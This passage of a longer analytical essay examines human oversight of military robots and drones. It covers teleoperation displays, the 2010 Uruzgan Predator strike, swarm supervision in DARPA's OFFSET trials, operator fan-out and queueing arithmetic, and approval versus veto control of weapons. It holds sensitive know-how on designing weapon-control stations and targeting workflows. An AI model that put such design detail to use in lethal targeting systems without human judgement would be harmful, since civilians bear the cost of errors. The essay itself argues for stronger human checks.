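| Follow a set route with a real robot more than 700 metres away (8 people) | 553 seconds, 83 collisions | 270 seconds, 6 collisions |
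| Explore an unknown simulated room (30 people per display) | 57% could not finish | 30% could not finish |
| Search simulated corridors for flags with a movable camera (44 people per display) | 250 seconds, 6.0 collisions each | 157 seconds, 0.6 collisions each |
| Check simulated cells for people within 6 minutes (18 people) | 18.1 places identified | 21.1 places identified |
| Identify hidden objects with a real robot (the same 18 people) | 44.5 seconds per object | 40.0 seconds per object |

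The combined display improved people's driving much more than their ability to identify things. In the last experiment, it made no significant difference to how many objects they found or how long the search took. The robots were unarmed, many of the participants were school and college students visiting a science museum, and the floors were flat. A road with ditches, dust and moving people would be harder to map. The results are good evidence that an operator with a combined display will hit fewer walls, which leaves her more attention for other things, but much weaker evidence that she will be able to tell civilians from fighters.

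Another of the experiments shows that adding a window may not help. Participants drove through mazes with only a map, only video, or both. In simulation, people with separate windows were fastest with the map alone, and adding video slowed them down. In a real building, video was more useful than the map, and adding the map in a separate window saved no time. With the combined display, adding video did no harm in simulation, and having both worked best in the real building. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that separate windows compete for the operator's attention.

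The display also made up for some latency. Eighteen volunteers drove a simulated robot through corridors 2 metres wide with delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second. Compared with separate windows, the combined display cut their times by 27, 26 and 19 per cent respectively. It cut collisions by 84, 65 and 27 per cent, so the safety benefit shrank quickly as the delay grew. People using the combined display with half a second of delay took about as long as people using separate windows with none. Together with the 27 per cent time saving at zero delay, this implies that the first half-second of delay lengthened a run by roughly a third, even with the better display.

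A predictive display deals with latency more directly. In the route-following experiments, Nielsen and colleagues used a simple version called quickening. When the operator pushes the joystick, the station immediately moves the robot's model through the scene by the predicted amount, and later sensor readings correct any error. Quickening probably contributed to the large gains in the first two rows of the table. But it predicts only the robot's movement. If a child steps into the road, the operator still sees the child late, and because the scene responds smoothly, she may forget that the video is old. On an armed robot, the display should show the video's age as a number whenever the gun is ready to fire.

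Extra views help if the operator can relate them to the rest of the display. With separate windows, a movable camera saved no time in the corridor search. Drivers stopped at each junction to turn the camera, look, and centre it again. With the combined display they generally kept moving, because they could see which way the camera was pointing. A second view should also come from a different camera. In 2012 a Predator crashed into a barrier while taking off in Afghanistan after its camera turret rolled without a command. The faulty turret misled both the pilot and the sensor operator, and the U.S. Air Force board blamed them for not using different video sources.

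Other additions have had mixed results. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues put a coloured border round the video, green on the side where the radio signal was stronger and red where it was weaker, so that the operator knew which way to drive to keep the link. Participants found more objects and abandoned fewer missions because of connection problems with the border than with an ordinary signal bar. Han, Norton and colleagues tested sound in *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (2021). Their 11 participants, eight of them first responders, searched for simulated threats while repeating sequences of directions from memory. The experimenters presented the threat locations and the directions as pictures or as sounds, in all four combinations, and found no significant difference in workload or performance. Such a small experiment could have missed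 a modest benefit, but a designer can't assume that moving information from the screen to a headset makes the work easier.

Rea and Seo (2022) concluded in *Still Not Solved*, an informal survey of the research, that teleoperation was still difficult even for experts. A single robot could need several specialised operators, who still struggled with basic collision avoidance. Extra sensors can give an operator more data than she can attend to, and hiding some of it behind tabs reduces the load but makes the data slower to reach. The survey concentrated on non-expert users and left out work mainly about expert uses such as space and surgery, so it does not assess trained military crews. Its criticism of interfaces still applies to them, because Rea and Seo suspect that large crews may partly be a way of coping with poor interfaces.

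*A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces for Primitive Manipulation* (2026), which deals with handling objects, still recommends interfaces that combine or switch between methods of control to reduce the operator's workload. Better displays have made driving safer, but they have not made remote control easy. Most of the experiments measured driving time and collisions, not how well operators made decisions about people.

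### Piloted drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made teleoperation routine in combat. Pilots on both sides wear goggles that show the view from a small drone's camera, and many steer the drone by hand all the way to its target. A pilot often works with at least one other person, who may navigate, watch video from a reconnaissance drone or prepare the explosives. Ukrainian units also drive ground robots remotely, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

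On a radio link, the picture often breaks up as the drone descends behind trees or buildings, just when the target is largest on the screen and the pilot has a last chance to turn away. Since 2024 both armies have increasingly used drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands, so an enemy cannot jam the link and the picture can stay clear until impact. But the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable can catch or snap. Cables also broke or limited what ground robots could do when rescue teams used them at the World Trade Center and Fukushima.

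For oversight, the clear picture that the cable provides in the last few seconds may matter more than its resistance to jamming. A pilot who can still see the target just before impact can notice, for example, that a person beside a truck is a child. Whether pilots use that chance still depends on their orders, their training and what they expect to see.

### Four hours of watching in Uruzgan

Investigators have documented one airstrike in unusual detail. At about 5 a.m. on 21 February 2010, a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada began watching vehicles in central Afghanistan, and continued for almost four hours. US Special Forces and Afghan troops, who were searching the village of Khod several miles to the south, suspected that the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack them. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) recounts that two US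 Army helicopters destroyed the three vehicles at 8.46. U.S. Forces Afghanistan acknowledged in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) that the vehicles had been carrying more than 30 civilians, and that the strike had killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

The case is only a partial test of teleoperation, because the Predator flew much of the time without continuous steering, other aircraft fired, and the ground force commander in Khod made the decision. But the sensor operator in Nevada aimed the camera by hand, and the pilot described what it showed to an air controller beside the commander. This was a favourable setting for testing whether constant human attention to a hand-aimed camera guarantees good judgement. The crew had far more help than the operator on the road, and far more time than the 45 seconds that operator needed to check Robot 4's request. Three people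 in Nevada worked with one aircraft, and a team of video analysts in Florida doubled its staffing in every position during the night.

Some of the failures came from the camera and the station. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on the blog Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the night from the investigation file. Adding analysts meant that more people were looking at the same narrow view. Before sunrise the crew watched in infrared, which shows heat instead of colour. The sensor operator found it weird that the men all had a cold spot on their chests, and the pilot assumed that they were hiding things in their clothes. From about 14,000 feet, the crew also struggled to judge where the roads led. "I can't tell!" the pilot said while trying to see whether the vehicles were turning south towards the troops. In the transcript quoted by CorpWatch, one speaker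 remarked after the strike that the passengers had seemed to wear only black until then, and another that the women and children might never have got out at the stops.

The Predator's camera may have been too coarse in any case. CorpWatch says that the older camera, standard for most of two decades, produced images of 512 by 480 pixels, which are not sharp enough to reliably distinguish a man from a woman or child. It doesn't establish which camera the aircraft carried that night. After a Predator strike killed two American servicemen in Afghanistan in April 2011, the father of one of them watched the video and saw three blobs that he could not recognise as human.

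At Uruzgan, though, people did see signs that should have raised doubts, and the information changed on its way to the commander. The analysts could send text messages to the crew and to an operations centre in Kandahar, but could not contact the air controller directly. They reported at least one child near one of the vehicles at 5.36, and two at 5.38. The pilot passed this on as two "possible" children. He later explained that the crew added the word when they were unsure of an analyst's report. The controller therefore could not tell whether the doubt was the analysts' or the crew's. At 5.41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the possible use of human shields without asking the analysts. Two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, again without consulting the analysts,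 and the pilot reported "early teens". The analysts then revised their count to a single adolescent.

The most serious omission was that the crew never gave the controller the lead analyst's assessment of where the vehicles were going. The vehicles turned west at about 6.55, away from the most direct route to Khod. Soon after 7.10, the analyst wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the troops. The pilot continued to look for roads that would bring the vehicles back. According to Holder, they were 21 kilometres from the village when the helicopters struck.

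Other reports changed in meaning as people relayed them. The commander had declared a precautionary alert to bring aircraft closer, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a call to help troops already in a fight. In Kandahar, the Predator's video played on a large screen, but the inexperienced officer on the night shift made no entry in the mission log for two hours and woke none of his superiors. Nobody watching there used the video to question the account that the commander was hearing.

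The crew's expectations influenced how they interpreted the images. They took the passengers' dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban, although it is an ordinary Muslim practice. When they saw no rifles, they supposed that the men had left them in the vehicles. Expectations also influenced the analysts, who supported the crew's reports of rifles. After the strike, nobody found any weapons. One of the army's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm a good target, and 13 where they altered the analysts' assessments to fit.

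The crew's commanding officer objected that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before the Predator arrived, and that the crew's private grumbling had not affected what the pilot reported by radio. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory finds some merit on both sides, because the crew joined an interpretation that others had already formed and then strengthened it. The pilot's own defence was that assuming an attack was the "most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground. That reasoning leaves out the danger of being wrong about the people in the vehicles.

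The army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed both the Predator crew and the command posts. According to a summary by U.S. Forces Afghanistan, the crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force, while the command posts failed to analyse the situation. Four officers received reprimands and two received admonishments. The army could not discipline the Air Force crew, so it asked the Air Force to investigate them. McHale found no breach of the rules of engagement. Holder argues that this is part of the problem, because the people involved concentrated on meeting the conditions for a lawful strike and never seriously considered that the passengers might be civilians.

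Nobody outside the investigation can say exactly how much of the error came from the image, because the military has not released the Predator's video and most of the text messages between the analysts and the crew are not public. The aftermath supports blaming both the image and the watchers' expectation of an enemy force. Within six minutes of the strike somebody reported women at the scene, and within 25 minutes somebody identified children. By then it was daylight and the survivors were outside the vehicles, which made them easier to see, but the watchers had also stopped looking for an enemy force.

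Still, some of the failures are easy to separate. A sharper camera might have settled whether there were children near the vehicles at 5.36, but it would not have helped the lead analyst's message reach the commander. A shared screen might have, if it had shown him her words, her name and the time without the crew having to repeat them. Neither would have corrected the belief that praying men were Taliban. Correcting that requires someone whose job is to argue that the target is innocent, and who has enough standing for others to listen.

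Manual control of the camera may even have reinforced the crew's mistake. Because they believed the men were armed, they discussed where weapons might be hidden and how to position the aircraft to see them. A person who steers a camera chooses what evidence to collect, and people who expect a weapon tend to look for one. The operator of Robot 4 could do the same at the culvert. If she zooms in on the long object, she will learn more about it but nothing about the bucket, the drain or the second person. When she prepares to fire, the station can return her to the wide view and show, in the observer's own words, any report of a child or a retreat that she has not yet resolved. She will then have the contrary evidence in front of her when she decides, though she can still decide badly.

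## Using supervisory control: setting goals and deciding how many robots

When the operator on the road tells Robot 2 to search a field until noon, she decides where it may search and for how long, and leaves its route, speed and camera angles to the software. This division of work affects what she can still judge later. It also affects how often she must attend to the robot, and so how many robots she can supervise.

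### Goals, limits and plays

Operators instruct autonomous robots with a fairly small set of tools, each of which leaves some decisions to the machine:

| Instruction | What the person decides in advance | What the machine decides later |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The points the robot must pass, and their order | How to get from one point to the next and avoid obstacles |
| Search area | The boundary, and what to look for | The route, where to point the camera, and what counts as a find |
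| No-go zone | The ground the robot may not enter | How to get round it |
| No-fire zone | The places that no shot may reach | Whether a particular line of fire crosses the zone |
| Time limit | When a task or permission ends | How to use the time until then |
| Play | The tactic, the place, and any settings she fills in | Which robots take part, what each one does, and when one replaces another |

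The broader the instruction, the less the operator can predict the result. If she gives Robot 2 five waypoints, she can predict roughly where it will be in ten minutes, but if she gives it a search area, she knows only that it will be somewhere inside that area. She also relies on the software to recognise what she is looking for. If the software reports only people with long objects, a man with a pistol can walk through the area without setting off an alert.

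No-go and no-fire zones need separate boundaries on the map, because Robot 4 can stay out of the village and still fire into it. The no-fire zone is harder to enforce. If the software checks only whether the target is inside the zone, it will allow a shot at a man standing 50 metres short of the first houses, even though a bullet that misses will carry on towards them. The software has to check the line of fire well past the target. It also has to account for errors in the robot's position and aim. An aiming error of 1 degree moves the line of fire 3.5 metres sideways at a range of 200 metres, and 17 metres at a kilometre.

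An operator who sets a time limit also has to specify what the robot does when time runs out. If the operator enters only "until noon", the software may stop Robot 2 in the middle of the road, or drive it home past the village. Permission to fire should expire by the robot's own clock, so that it still ends on time if the radio link fails.

A play is a named tactic that bundles many smaller instructions. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried plays on a large scale in its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises in urban settings. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system used by one team, led by the company Raytheon BBN. The team's "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town. To inspect a building,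 the commander pointed at it in the model and chose the play "Surveil". Software called the dispatcher could then pick nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. When one drone's battery ran low, another could take its place. If the play failed, a synthetic voice announced "Surveil failed". In an account by Oregon State University, Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

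The commander could name particular robots, name a labelled group, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. Naming robots gave more control but took longer. It hardly matters which unarmed scout goes, so that choice can easily be left to software. When the robots are armed, the operator may want to choose herself, because the choice determines which gun is sent near someone's house.

Before a mission, the team also joined plays into a plan with several phases, typically gathering intelligence, locating an important target and then securing it. A play could start on a signal from the commander or from software, or when an earlier play finished. The choice of trigger matters a great deal for oversight, because a commander who has to start the phase in which robots act against a target can first look at what they have found. If that phase starts automatically when the search ends, the robots act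 without anyone having decided that the search found the right target.

Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, proposed a similar interface for one person working with two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter. The operator would begin with a template for a task such as reconnaissance, or finding and destroying roadside bombs. She would have to supply some settings but could leave others to the software. The researchers also wanted the operator to choose when to delegate more, since automation that changed its own role without her knowledge could become unpredictable.

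Their paper presents a design without test results, but its distinction between compulsory and optional settings suits armed robots. On the road, the station could make the UN text's limits on area, duration and number of engagements compulsory settings for any play that involves the guns, and leave each box empty for the operator to fill in. If the station offers a standard end time of six hours and the operator accepts it without looking, the programmer who chose that default has in effect set the limit.

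Experiments give some support to combining plays with finer instructions. In 2005 Raja Parasuraman and others tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervised up to eight robots. People did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. A flexible interface helped people supervising four robots but not those supervising eight, who may have had too little time to choose how to instruct each robot. Freedy and colleagues regard the experiments as only a partial validation, in a relatively simple task.

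Help with planning may also improve a supervisor's later knowledge of the robots. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Stubbs and others, in which operators explored a simulated site with a software "proxy" that helped with the plan and supervised the less capable robots. People who had the proxy explored more efficiently and understood more accurately what the robots could do. For the operator on the road, that would include knowing that Robot 2 cannot see a ditch in long grass, so she could mark the ditch as a no-go zone.

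### Supervising and steering compared

Direct comparisons mostly favour supervisory control over teleoperation, at least when the operator has other work to do. In a simulation by Chen and Joyner (2009), participants worked as gunners, finding and firing at targets, while also looking after a ground robot. Depending on the condition, they steered the robot, managed it while it drove semi-autonomously, or only monitored it. They also occasionally had to communicate with the gunner's crew. According to Chen and colleagues, performance fell when several complex tasks overloaded people. When the robot had some autonomy, they could concentrate on the complex tasks and step in only when necessary.

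Telling a fighter from a farmer is a complex task too. An operator has more attention left for the man at the culvert if she doesn't have to steer Robot 2 out of a ditch, but only if Robot 2 can get out by itself. A robot that needs help every few seconds is more annoying than one she steers and just as demanding.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018), a review of research on people working with robot swarms, reports that Kolling and others found even simple autonomous swarms did better in simulated foraging missions than people who controlled the robots' low-level actions. People were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings. Foraging benefits from steady, repetitive coverage, as does much of the work on the road, such as sweeping a camera over 500 metres of empty verge. The person is there to handle irregular events, such as a truck stopping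 at a culvert.

The comparisons favour supervisory control less when researchers measure what people know. Hussein and Abbass cite work by Gombolay and others in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates, but were less aware of what the team was doing as its autonomy increased. A gunner who lets the robot drive itself may shoot better but not know where it has been. That may be worthwhile if the robot is unarmed, but if it has a machine gun, she needs to find out where it has been before she can judge a request to fire.

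### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle at once. A simple formula estimates it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to put it back to work.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot on the road works alone for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 20, perhaps to choose a way round an obstacle. These times, like the others for the road, are illustrative. One robot's cycle lasts 60 + 20 = 80 seconds, which is long enough for the operator to give 20 seconds each to four robots. She helps Robot 1 until second 20, Robot 2 until second 40, Robot 3 until second 60 and Robot 4 until second 80, when Robot 1 needs her again. The number of robots is the cycle divided by the interaction time, (60 + 20) / 20, which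 equals 60 / 20 + 1. The "+ 1" is the robot she is helping.

The formula also shows why a person can usually teleoperate only one robot. A robot that stops or drifts as soon as the operator looks away has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

An operator could keep up the 80-second schedule only if she never needed a moment to notice a request or to work out where a robot was. A common correction adds the time that a robot waits for attention to the interaction time. If the average wait is 20 seconds, the result is

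60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5

In practice she can supervise two robots, since nobody can supervise half of one.

A 20-second wait is realistic even for an attentive operator, because several robots can need help at once. Hussein and Abbass describe a model by Donmez and others that treats the supervisor as a server handling a queue one task at a time. The table gives results for a simple queue of this kind, which keeps the averages of 60 and 20 seconds but lets individual times vary randomly (both sets of times follow exponential distributions).

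| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for her attention | Robots working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | None | 0.8 |
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 seconds | 2.7 |

When an operator controls four robots, each waits an average of 21 seconds for her, even though she is idle a fifth of the time. This happens because sometimes no robot needs her and sometimes three do at once. Each extra robot also raises the average number working by less than the one before. A fifth raises it by only 0.3 and makes all five wait longer.

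The corrected formula is also rough. While Robot 3 waits in the queue, the operator is often helping Robot 1, and the correction counts those seconds against her twice. It is still a better starting point than the original formula, which assumes that no robot ever waits.

### What the formula leaves out

Fan-out measures how many robots an operator can keep working, but it doesn't account for the time she needs to judge their targets. If a designer fills all her time with driving problems, she has none left for the decisions that must stay with a human. In the earlier example at dusk, the operator needed 45 seconds to check one request to fire. If she is already serving four robots on the 80-second schedule, she has no spare time, so the check puts every robot 45 seconds behind and she never catches up. With two robots, she has 40 spare seconds in each cycle, and the same check may delay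 one of them by only 5 seconds.

Neglect time also usually measures how long a robot goes without needing help, not how well it watches its sector. Robot 3 can drive up and down its sector for an hour without getting stuck, miss every person who walks through, and still score well on the formula. To make neglect time relevant to oversight, an evaluator would have to define it as the period for which the robot's detections stay accurate enough, and count the people it missed as well as the obstacles it hit.

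The formula also gives a higher fan-out when the operator rushes. If she cuts her interaction time from 20 seconds to 5 by glancing at the picture and pressing "continue", her fan-out rises from 4 to 13. The increase is the same whether she has found a better way of working or has stopped checking.

Averages also hide busy periods. If a convoy drives along the road, all four robots will report it within a couple of minutes. Requests sometimes cluster by chance, but a convoy, a dust storm or a failing radio mast reliably makes them cluster. Switching between robots adds to the workload, because the operator has to recover her understanding of each one. The number of robots should therefore be based on the busiest period the operator can expect, not the average one.

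Giving an operator too few robots can also cause problems. Hussein and Abbass note that very low workload harms performance and can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor automation lose awareness and skill. An operator who watches one reliable robot on an empty road for six hours may respond worse to the first truck than one who has been moderately busy. Extra robots are a poor remedy if they create more work just as the truck arrives. The operator could instead check earlier detections or plan the next patrol, since she can drop either task immediately.

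### Limits measured in simulation

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) made one of the best-known estimates of an operator's capacity. In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets while being interrupted by messages. Chen and colleagues give the limit as 16 missiles, but 12 is a more cautious figure because the people supervising 16 had already begun to perform worse. The result is similar to findings that air traffic controllers could handle up to around 17 aircraft.

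These numbers depend on how little attention each missile needed, since the missiles flew themselves and the operator's job was to choose which one to send towards a target. Other studies found lower limits for drones, and in many cases people could supervise fewer vehicles as manual work increased. Cummings and others estimated in 2007 that one person could control four or five vehicles if automation handled routine navigation and motion. A ground robot that keeps encountering ditches and fallen branches is likely to need more attention than a missile in open sky.

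Participants under time pressure also lowered their standards, often redirecting a missile that was good enough for the task when a better one was available. With missiles, this may waste some fuel or leave a missile out of position for the next target. But an operator who settles for a good-enough look at a man by the road could kill a farmer, and a score based on completed missions might not reflect that mistake.

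*Human – Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), which covers 53 works and was written for Canada's defence department, found a similar gap between performance and understanding in research on uncrewed vehicles. Giving a person more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. Automation and multisensory interfaces relieved some of the strain. An operator can therefore sometimes perform as well while understanding less of what her robots are doing. For human oversight, that loss is a reason to assign fewer robots even if performance holds up.

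In 2012 the reviewers wrote that most situations still required several people to operate one vehicle, and that nobody had yet enabled one person to operate several vehicles for military use.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Nine years after that review, the evidence on unarmed scouting looks different, largely because of the OFFSET trials. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* gives the swarm's size as 130. Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title.

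The researchers measured workload as well as success. Wearable sensors recorded signals such as heart-rate variability and posture, and a meter recorded background noise. Every 5 seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload. It classified 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes in nearly 17 hours. The commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes.

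This is much better evidence than a promotional video, and it shows that a person can send a large swarm round a mock town without being overloaded most of the time. But Adams and colleagues also report that the estimates often crossed the overload threshold. The 32 minutes were probably many short peaks, and the total does not show what the swarm was doing during them. If the peaks came when several robots had just found something, the operator was overloaded when careful judgement was most needed.

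The measurements are also limited because they come from only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and each used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week. The algorithm was trained on a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft, a rather different job. It also relied on a model for the visual part of the workload, although the commander spent the shift looking into a headset. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might find the work harder, or might show strain that the estimates would miss.

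The way the trial represented people is a more serious limitation for armed robots. Printed square codes, which cameras can read easily, stood in for civilians, enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence. When a robot recognised a code, software looked up its meaning in a table, so no commander had to decide whether a man was holding a spade or a rifle. The robots still had to find the codes, often in difficult places, and the enemies could disable the robots. The trial was therefore a demanding test of directing robots, but it barely tested the choice of human targets.

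A ratio of one to 100 also counts only the operator. Helpers changed the drones' batteries during missions, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the simulated enemy had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the system of another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support personnel. That team's commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the robots. Two programmes can therefore report the same ratio when one counts the whole crew and the other counts only the operator.

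The most useful lesson for a designer may be to count groups of robots instead of individual robots. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN told Popular Science that the operator was "interacting with things as a collective, not as individuals". One picture of the interface shows six groups of robots beginning a mission, and another shows a panel with five plays. A commander who divides 100 robots into six groups has roughly six activities to follow. The fan-out formula can then apply to groups, so a person who can handle six activities might direct six robots or 600, depending on the size of the groups.

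Grouping lets a commander direct more robots because the robots in a group share a task. Ten drones can inspect one building under one instruction, and if one fails, another takes over. Grouping does not increase the number of people she can assess, however. She can order ten armed robots to surround a building with a single command, but if one robot sees a fighter at the front door while another sees a child at the back window, she would have to judge the two people separately.

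### Drone wingmen and the Orchestrator

The US Air Force calls its planned "loyal wingman" aircraft Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade, and plans to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air.

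On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that the service might "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. He said the mental load was already overwhelming operators. He wanted an interface like that of a mobile phone, a very complex device that is simple to use, and he wanted decisions about where to point and what to shoot to become largely intuitive.

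The warning is well founded. A pilot with drone wingmen resembles the gunner in Chen and Joyner's experiment, because flying the crewed aircraft is already a full job. Proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and Trevithick writes that the number the Air Force now expects is not entirely clear. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each interaction with a drone takes 10 seconds and flying takes half the pilot's time. With three drones, each one operates alone for 50 seconds between interactions. With eight, each operates alone for 150 seconds, long enough for a great deal to change in air combat. Both schedules leave the pilot no time for anything unexpected.

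Cropsey's proposed remedy needs some care. A simple screen helps if it removes fuel readings the pilot doesn't need, but it could also remove a reason not to fire. At Uruzgan, the account that reached the ground commander left out the lead analyst's view that the vehicles were driving away. Deciding by intuition is harmless when turning a drone left, but an intuitive decision about whom to kill may be quick without being sound. Cropsey wants faster decisions, but his advice that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt" also warns against recklessness.

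The proposed ratios have not been demonstrated. Trevithick's outlet, TWZ, has reported that an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44, one of the two new designs, from the cockpit. That flight shows that a pilot can command a drone while flying, but not that the same pilot could direct eight drones in a battle and judge each target properly.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme has the broader aim of letting one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries the department's announcement of 19 November. A competition for industry began on 13 January and evaluated software that can give tasks to many kinds of vehicle. An official promised that the programme would cut operator workload, but the announcement includes no workload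 data or operator-to-vehicle ratio. The department says it will publish the results when the competition is complete.

Common software could well reduce the operator's work. An operator who now needs one screen for a boat and another for a drone, with different symbols and menus, could use a single map and the same few plays for both. But a mixed fleet also gives her more kinds of failure to understand. A boat that loses its link may drift, a drone may run out of battery and a ground robot may sit still. Bray-Miners and colleagues identified one person's control of mixed air and ground vehicles as a gap in the research. OFFSET partly filled that gap for small scouts. For a mixed armed fleet, an evaluator would still want to know how often the operator noticed a vehicle's mistake, as well as how many vehicles she launched.

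Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli drone-maker Aeronautics Group says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several uncrewed aircraft. A buyer should ask how many aircraft were active at once, what each one did by itself, who else was helping, and what happened when two needed attention at the same time. For an armed system, the buyer should also ask whether the operator had to identify people, and how many of those identifications were wrong.

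### Choosing a number for the road

The operator on the road needs separate limits for how many robots she keeps moving and how many requests to fire she judges at once. With 60 seconds of neglect time and 20 seconds of interaction time, she could probably keep two or three robots working without long waits, according to the queueing model. Better driving software might raise the neglect time to 5 minutes, and the basic formula would then allow 16 robots. But she would still need 45 seconds to check a man's surroundings at dusk, and in the earlier example she finished the second of two simultaneous requests too late, so her limit for such decisions is one request at a time.

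A designer could therefore let all four robots search but allow only one at a time to request permission to fire, while the others keep watching with their guns on safe. If nearby soldiers depend on the robots for protection, a second robot might have to wait its turn while those soldiers are under attack. A second operator who only judges requests would shorten that wait, though the two operators would need to agree on who is responsible for each gun. If the army can't provide a second operator and can't accept the wait, it should give the single operator fewer armed robots.

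## Designing how the operator approves or stops an action

A robot waiting for the operator's attention needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Approval control and veto control can use the same screen, camera picture and buttons, but they differ in what the robot does when the operator doesn't answer.

### What the robot does without an answer

Suppose Robot 4's software detects a man on the road and proposes an action. Under approval control, the robot sends a request with the evidence its designer chose to include. The operator checks the request and presses "approve" or "reject". If she approves, the robot confirms that the conditions still hold, acts, and reports the result. If no answer arrives before the request expires, the robot keeps watching.

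Under veto control, the robot sends a notice with a countdown. The operator can check the same evidence and press "stop", but the robot acts if no stop command arrives before the countdown ends.

| The operator | Approval control | Veto control |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and agrees | She approves, and the robot acts | She does nothing, and the robot acts |
| Looks and disagrees | The robot holds, even if she never presses "reject" | The robot holds only if her veto arrives in time |
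| Looks and is unsure | The robot holds while she thinks | The robot acts when the countdown ends |
| Is busy with another robot | The request waits or expires | The robot acts |
| Has lost the radio link | The robot holds | The robot acts, unless the designer has made it hold when the link fails |

An operator may be silent because they agree, because they are looking at Robot 1, or because their vehicle has just been hit. The robot cannot distinguish these cases, so it acts in all of them under veto control and in none of them under approval control.

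A designer can make veto control somewhat safer. Robot 4 could start its countdown only after the station confirms that the notice is on the screen, and cancel the countdown if the link drops in either direction. But the station can't confirm that anybody has read the notice. The operator also has to choose between stopping the robot in the first few seconds, when she has hardly seen the evidence, and using the countdown to look, which may lead her to press the button too late.

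Veto control makes sense where failing to act is more dangerous than acting wrongly and the situation is well understood. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) accept it for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a critical state, but consider it dangerous in military command, where uncertainty is high. Their example is the American Patriot air-defence missile system. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot units working under veto control shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted that they lacked training, so they might have approved the same shots if the system had required their consent. But under approval control, a crew that could not make sense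 of the screen in 15 seconds could have prevented the launch by doing nothing.

In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, which Chen and colleagues describe, most airline pilots preferred approval control in normal circumstances because it gave them more control. They preferred veto control when they were short of time or had a heavy workload, and when a task was very complex or not critical. That preference is reasonable for tasks that are not critical, but switching a gun to veto control when the operator is busy would be a mistake, because a busy operator is most likely to miss the notice.

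### How many requests one person can check

The default matters a great deal in the running example, whose figures are all illustrative. Each of the four robots sends a request every two minutes, perhaps to follow a vehicle, approach a person or fire, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each request. She has 4 × 20 = 80 seconds of checking to do in every 120 seconds, so she is busy two-thirds of the time.

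Now suppose that the station uses veto control with a 10-second window. A window that opens at a random moment has a two-thirds chance of finding her in the middle of another check. On average she is halfway through that check, and in half of these cases she still needs more than 10 seconds to finish it. The chance that the window closes before she can look is therefore

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The robots send 120 requests an hour, so about 40 actions an hour would go ahead without anyone looking at them. This calculation ignores queues. If requests arrive at random and she works through all of them in order, some will wait behind others, and just over half of the windows will close before she looks.

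Even if the operator is free to respond to the notice immediately, she cannot finish a 20-second check in a 10-second window. The next table, which also ignores queues, shows how long the window has to be.

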